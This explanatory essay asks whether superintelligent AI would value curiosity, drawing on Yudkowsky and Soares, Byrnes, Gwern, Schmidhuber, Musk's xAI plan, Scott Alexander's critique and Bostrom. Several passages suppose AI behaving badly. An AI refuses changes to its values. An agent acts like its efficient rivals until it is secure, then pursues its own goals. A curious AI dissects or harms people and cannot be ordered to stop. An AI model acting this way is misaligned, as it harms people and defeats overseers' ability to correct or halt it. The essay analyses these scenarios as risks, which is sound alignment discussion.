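A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people may only be trying to win. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, probably wouldn't value discovery for its own sake. "Convergent" here describes a trait that capable minds would arrive at from very different starting points. Some people hope that a superintelligence would value discovery in this way, and they expect it to fill the future with novelty and variety, or at least to find humans too interesting to destroy.

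### Why a mind without curiosity would not add it

Under this argument, an agent still needs to investigate what it doesn't understand, because otherwise it will be bad at predicting the world and at changing it. In humans, an emotion drives this investigation, and the emotion has separable parts. People feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and approve of it because they think knowledge is worth having for itself. A mind could instead decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, as the delivery robot did with its notice board, and have none of these parts.

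Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether such a mind would want to add the emotion. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to make it able to be happy. The AI correctly predicts that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would then spend some resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. It refuses because it judges the offer by what it wants now.

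One argument is that an advanced agent would refuse to value curiosity as an end in itself. It could already investigate things when that was useful, and enjoying investigation might lead it to investigate when it wasn't. Similarly, you already open car doors when you need to get in, and a pill that made you love opening them might leave you opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

Human curiosity is also an imperfect guide to what is worth knowing. For a long time people were satisfied with an angry god as the explanation of thunder, and many students are bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation. Human curiosity has not had time to evolve to suit modern science, but a mind that calculated what was worth knowing could redirect its attention quickly.

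Their example about novelty is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe in advance. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might use one of them and a million years to try every plausible cheesecake, without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that kind until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

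A simplified version shows why so small a share of the resources is enough. Suppose the agent will eat N cheesecakes, each recipe has a random tastiness between 0 and 1, and the agent decides beforehand to try n recipes and then repeat the best. The best of n recipes has an average tastiness of n/(n + 1), so the expected total is

n/2 + (N − n)·n/(n + 1)

The agent gets the most tastiness when it tries about √(2N) recipes, where N is the number of cheesecakes it will eat. With a million cheesecakes to eat, it should try about 1,400 recipes, or 0.14% of the total. With a trillion, it should try about 1.4 million, or 0.00014%. An agent that never repeated a recipe would get only about half as much tastiness.

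The calculation assumes that recipes and tastes never change. If they changed, the agent would have to keep checking, like the agent whose lever was occasionally reset. So the cheesecake example is good evidence that a capable agent needn't value novelty, but not that it would always stop exploring.

### Would a mind that loves discovery give it up?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training might produce something like curiosity. They say language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They expect these instincts to differ from human curiosity, and they think an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

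The titanium cubes example doesn't support this last step. The AI in it refuses to change because the change would sacrifice something it now wants. An AI that already wants discoveries for their own sake has the same reason to keep wanting them.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, spends 10 on research that helps it make cubes, and uses the other 90 to make 90 cubes. If it also had a curiosity drive, it would spend another 20 on 20 discoveries that don't help it make cubes, and would make only 70 cubes. Whether it should have the drive depends on how much it now values those discoveries.

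| Present worth of a useless discovery | Score with the drive | Score without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 90 | Don't adopt the drive |
| 2 cubes | 70 + 40 = 110 | 90 | Keep it |
| Half a cube | 70 + 10 = 80 | 90 | Discard it |

An agent that values a useless discovery at half a cube does care about discoveries, but its curiosity makes it sacrifice more of its other goals than it thinks the discoveries are worth. It is like a person who looks at the news more often than they think worthwhile.

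An agent that can fully control what it does has little to gain by giving up something it values, such as curiosity. If the plan it would follow without curiosity were better by its present values, it would follow that plan while still curious. Giving up curiosity makes sense if it was only ever a means to something else, if it pushes the agent into actions the agent doesn't endorse, or if merely having it harms the agent, for example because other agents exploit it.

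An agent that loved discovery could use its resources efficiently without giving up curiosity. It could calculate when it needed a better solar panel and still spend its spare resources on questions it found delightful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with limited resources will want to use them well whatever its goals are, and they expect this to push AIs towards calculation. But in a footnote they make an exception for AIs that prefer to seek information in an emotional way. People who learn that curiosity evolved because it was useful don't usually wish to be rid of it, which is some evidence that an advanced agent wouldn't discard it either.

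So the argument is strong against the view that every superintelligence would come to love discovery, but it is much weaker as a prediction about one that already loves discovery because of its training. How often training has this effect is an empirical question that is hard to answer from behaviour alone.

### Can calculation find what nobody knew to look for?

Calculating the value of information can replace curiosity only if the calculation is good enough, which is difficult when nobody can foresee how the information will be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a discoloured patch of ground. A curious person might dig there for no particular reason and find treasure, while a mind that had to identify a benefit before digging would walk past.

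One answer is that an agent doesn't need to identify a specific benefit before investigating something. The textbook formula for the value of information adds up the benefits of each specific answer, but an agent can also learn from past cases how often a certain kind of oddity turns out to matter. It might always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort.

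Suppose one in 1,000 odd patches hides a reward of 500, and each dig subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. A dig then brings in 0.5 on average before the subtraction, so the agent should dig, although it has no idea what it will find. But if it believed that only one patch in 10,000 hid anything, it would expect a dig to bring in only 0.05. It wouldn't dig, so it might never discover that its estimate was ten times too low, whereas an agent that simply liked digging would find out.

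This is the best argument for a built-in drive, and it is related to the trouble planners have with bad priors. It matters most for an agent that starts with no record of past discoveries. A superintelligence trained on human writing would know of thousands of cases in which idle investigation proved useful. Even that record may mislead it about very distant benefits. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for some two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and an agent that judged research by its results within a decade would have dropped the subject.

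Any real agent also has limits, and a separate reward for exploring can help a limited agent, as it helped the short-sighted bird. But the agent could get much of this benefit from a rule, such as spending one hour in twenty on anomalies, without valuing discoveries for their own sake. If the exploring appears to be failing, an agent that follows the rule for its results will eventually abandon it, while an agent with the drive will carry on. Carrying on is better only if the agent's judgement about failure is less reliable than the drive.

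### Needed early, removable later

A mind must learn to reason before it can reason about the value of information. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes this point in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post last revised in January 2026. He considers AIs that learn from scratch, as he thinks most of the human brain does, guided by reward signals from a smaller built-in system. He assumes that such an AI will need a curiosity drive early in training to work.

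He thinks designers could probably turn the drive off later. An AI that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell may seek out surprises because it has learned that doing so helps with inventions. An AI at the start of training knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't have learned this. Soares made much the same case as the book's supplement in an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. A commenter there raises the similar objection that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but something has to make it a superintelligence first.

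Byrnes doesn't think curiosity would be enough even early on, because it has no direction. An AI might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a very simple computer program with endlessly complicated output, and ignore people and technology. Human newborns seem to have a mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he expects an AI would need something similar.

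His premise fits a language model less well than an agent that starts from nothing, because a language model first learns from text by people who have already decided what to pay attention to. The Atari results support his claim that agents need directed exploration, but several methods explored this way without a curiosity reward. Removing the drive may also be harder than he suggests, since Forbes and colleagues phased out an Atari agent's novelty bonus and found that the agent still depended on it. An agent would have to learn to seek information for the sake of its task before its designers removed the reward.

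Turning off a reward also doesn't erase what the agent has learned to pursue. Byrnes distinguishes built-in drives, which determine the rewards, from explicit goals, which arise from those drives and everything the agent has learned. If an agent came to value discovery for its own sake while the reward was on, it might keep and protect that value after the reward was turned off. His view and the argument about titanium cubes are therefore compatible, but they leave open how a period of curiosity during training would affect the finished agent.

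In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern doubts that even the early drive is necessary. He sees curiosity as a trait that emerges only when the environment holds surprises, though not so many that learning is useless, and when the agent can remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough to benefit. This would explain why young animals are more curious than old ones.

AIs can avoid some of these conditions because they can share what they learn. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with a trained one. A large group of robots could also explore without any of them being curious. Each would act on one theory of the world with complete conviction until it succeeded or was destroyed, and a central model would learn from all of them. This is posterior sampling spread over a population. Gwern adds that an agent trained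 to explore optimally may look curious while it "places zero intrinsic value on information".

The proposal works best when failures do little damage and don't disrupt other robots' work. If a few robots fall down the stairs, the others can learn from it. If all of them act in the same laboratory or on the same power grid, one robot's confident mistake may ruin the experiment for the rest.

### Would a curious superintelligence protect people?

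Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the curiosity rewards of 1990 and 1991, predicted that AIs "will be very interested in us", according to The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, recorded in 2018, he said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the origins of their civilisation, but would lose interest once they understood these things and would then find other AIs the most interesting source of information.

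This follows from his theory of curiosity, in which a subject the agent has mastered brings no more reward. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber argued that people needn't fear such indifference, since being smarter than ants doesn't lead humans to kill them all. According to a description on VoiceRank, a podcast index, he also argued in a later interview that AI scientists would want to protect life because of their fascination with their origins. The ant comparison offers limited comfort, because although people rarely set out to exterminate ants, they do destroy nests when they want the land.

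Elon Musk made curiosity the basis of a safety plan when he launched his AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use and an AI taught to be good might become the opposite.

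Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, replied that the plan wouldn't work, and that success would be bad. He noted that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI, he argued, might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone, run simulations that need few resources, and dispose of the originals. Even if it began by studying flourishing people, it would eventually know enough about them and turn to something else. Soares similarly observes in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity.

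Alexander also doubts that anyone could install the intended kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for acting curious might explore Guatemalan jungles and the moons of Neptune throughout its training, and still have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. If its curiosity depended on a mathematical measure of complexity, it might prefer random noise to people. He suspects that something similarly boring would best satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity.

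The agents drawn to television static or a remote control support this suspicion. An agent rewarded for information gain would ignore the static, but it would stay interested in people only until it had learned enough about them. Musk's argument requires a reward that keeps humanity the most interesting thing available and makes leaving people free and unharmed the best way to study them. None of the rewards in the experiments has either property.

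The plan also wouldn't prevent an AI's goals from flipping into their opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that such flips happen, but if they did, a maximally curious AI could flip into one that loved dull moon rocks and hated interesting cities. His strongest practical objection is that Musk couldn't order an AI to stop if its deepest goal were curiosity. If he instead told an obedient AI to try being maximally curious and it began dissecting people, he could still call it off. Alexander likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe and objects only to making that goal the whole safety plan.

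Musk has continued to describe xAI's purpose in similar terms, with the emphasis on truth. In remarks transcribed in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk Discusses Robotics and Innovation with President Trump and Saudi Royalty*, he said the company's goal was a "maximally truth seeking AI" that would help to understand the universe. Seeking truth differs from curiosity, since an AI could answer every question honestly without asking any of its own.

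Musk discussed xAI's alignment plans again in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his critical commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi takes Musk to be content with a future in which AIs are conscious and intelligent, and not very concerned about whether humans survive. Zvi also reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there. If this reading is fair, Musk has given up his 2023 conclusion that a curious AI would look after people, which was the basis for treating curiosity as a safety plan.

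### What competition would preserve

An agent that wants to keep its love of discovery might still lose out to agents without it. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this kind of loss among humanity's descendants, including minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. He counted scientific discovery, along with humour, art and games, among the activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and he feared that unrestrained competition might favour minds that did nothing but work.

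Such activities evolved, so they must once have been compatible with success. Bostrom considers the explanation that some of them serve as displays, which are convincing because only a fit individual can spare the resources for them. But advanced minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as an inspection by a trusted auditor, and the displays would then only waste resources. He concludes that preventing the loss of these activities might take worldwide coordination to change what competition rewards.

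Competition would preserve useful investigation but could make curiosity as an end in itself rare. Agents that never investigated anything would fall behind in any world that still held useful surprises. But suppose that two kinds of agents investigate equally well when it is useful, and one also spends resources on useless discoveries and therefore leaves 5% fewer copies in each generation. If the two kinds start out equally numerous, the kind that pursues useless discoveries will make up about 0.6% of the population after 100 generations.

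The outcome reverses if their apparently useless discoveries are worth more than the resources they take. This might happen if the calculating agents systematically underestimate distant benefits, as with the prime numbers. Competition would then favour agents that love discovery, but their advantage would shrink as the calculating agents learned to estimate those benefits better.

Competition can also fail to remove a final value if the agent is patient about it. An agent that wants as many discoveries as possible over the whole future could behave like its efficient rivals until it was secure, then devote its resources to discovery. Selection acts on what agents do, so it wouldn't favor those rivals over this agent in the meantime. An impulse to investigate now has no such protection, because acting on it puts the agent at an immediate disadvantage. If a single agent wins early and faces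 no more rivals, selection stops, and the winner's own values determine whether it keeps exploring.

Training is a milder form of selection that already happens, and it favours whatever its objective rewards. Ye and colleagues trained small language models only on finishing tasks, and the models explored less afterwards, although exploring could have helped them later. Selection for efficiency can therefore remove useful curious behaviour as well as the love of discovery, if the benefits come after the selection.
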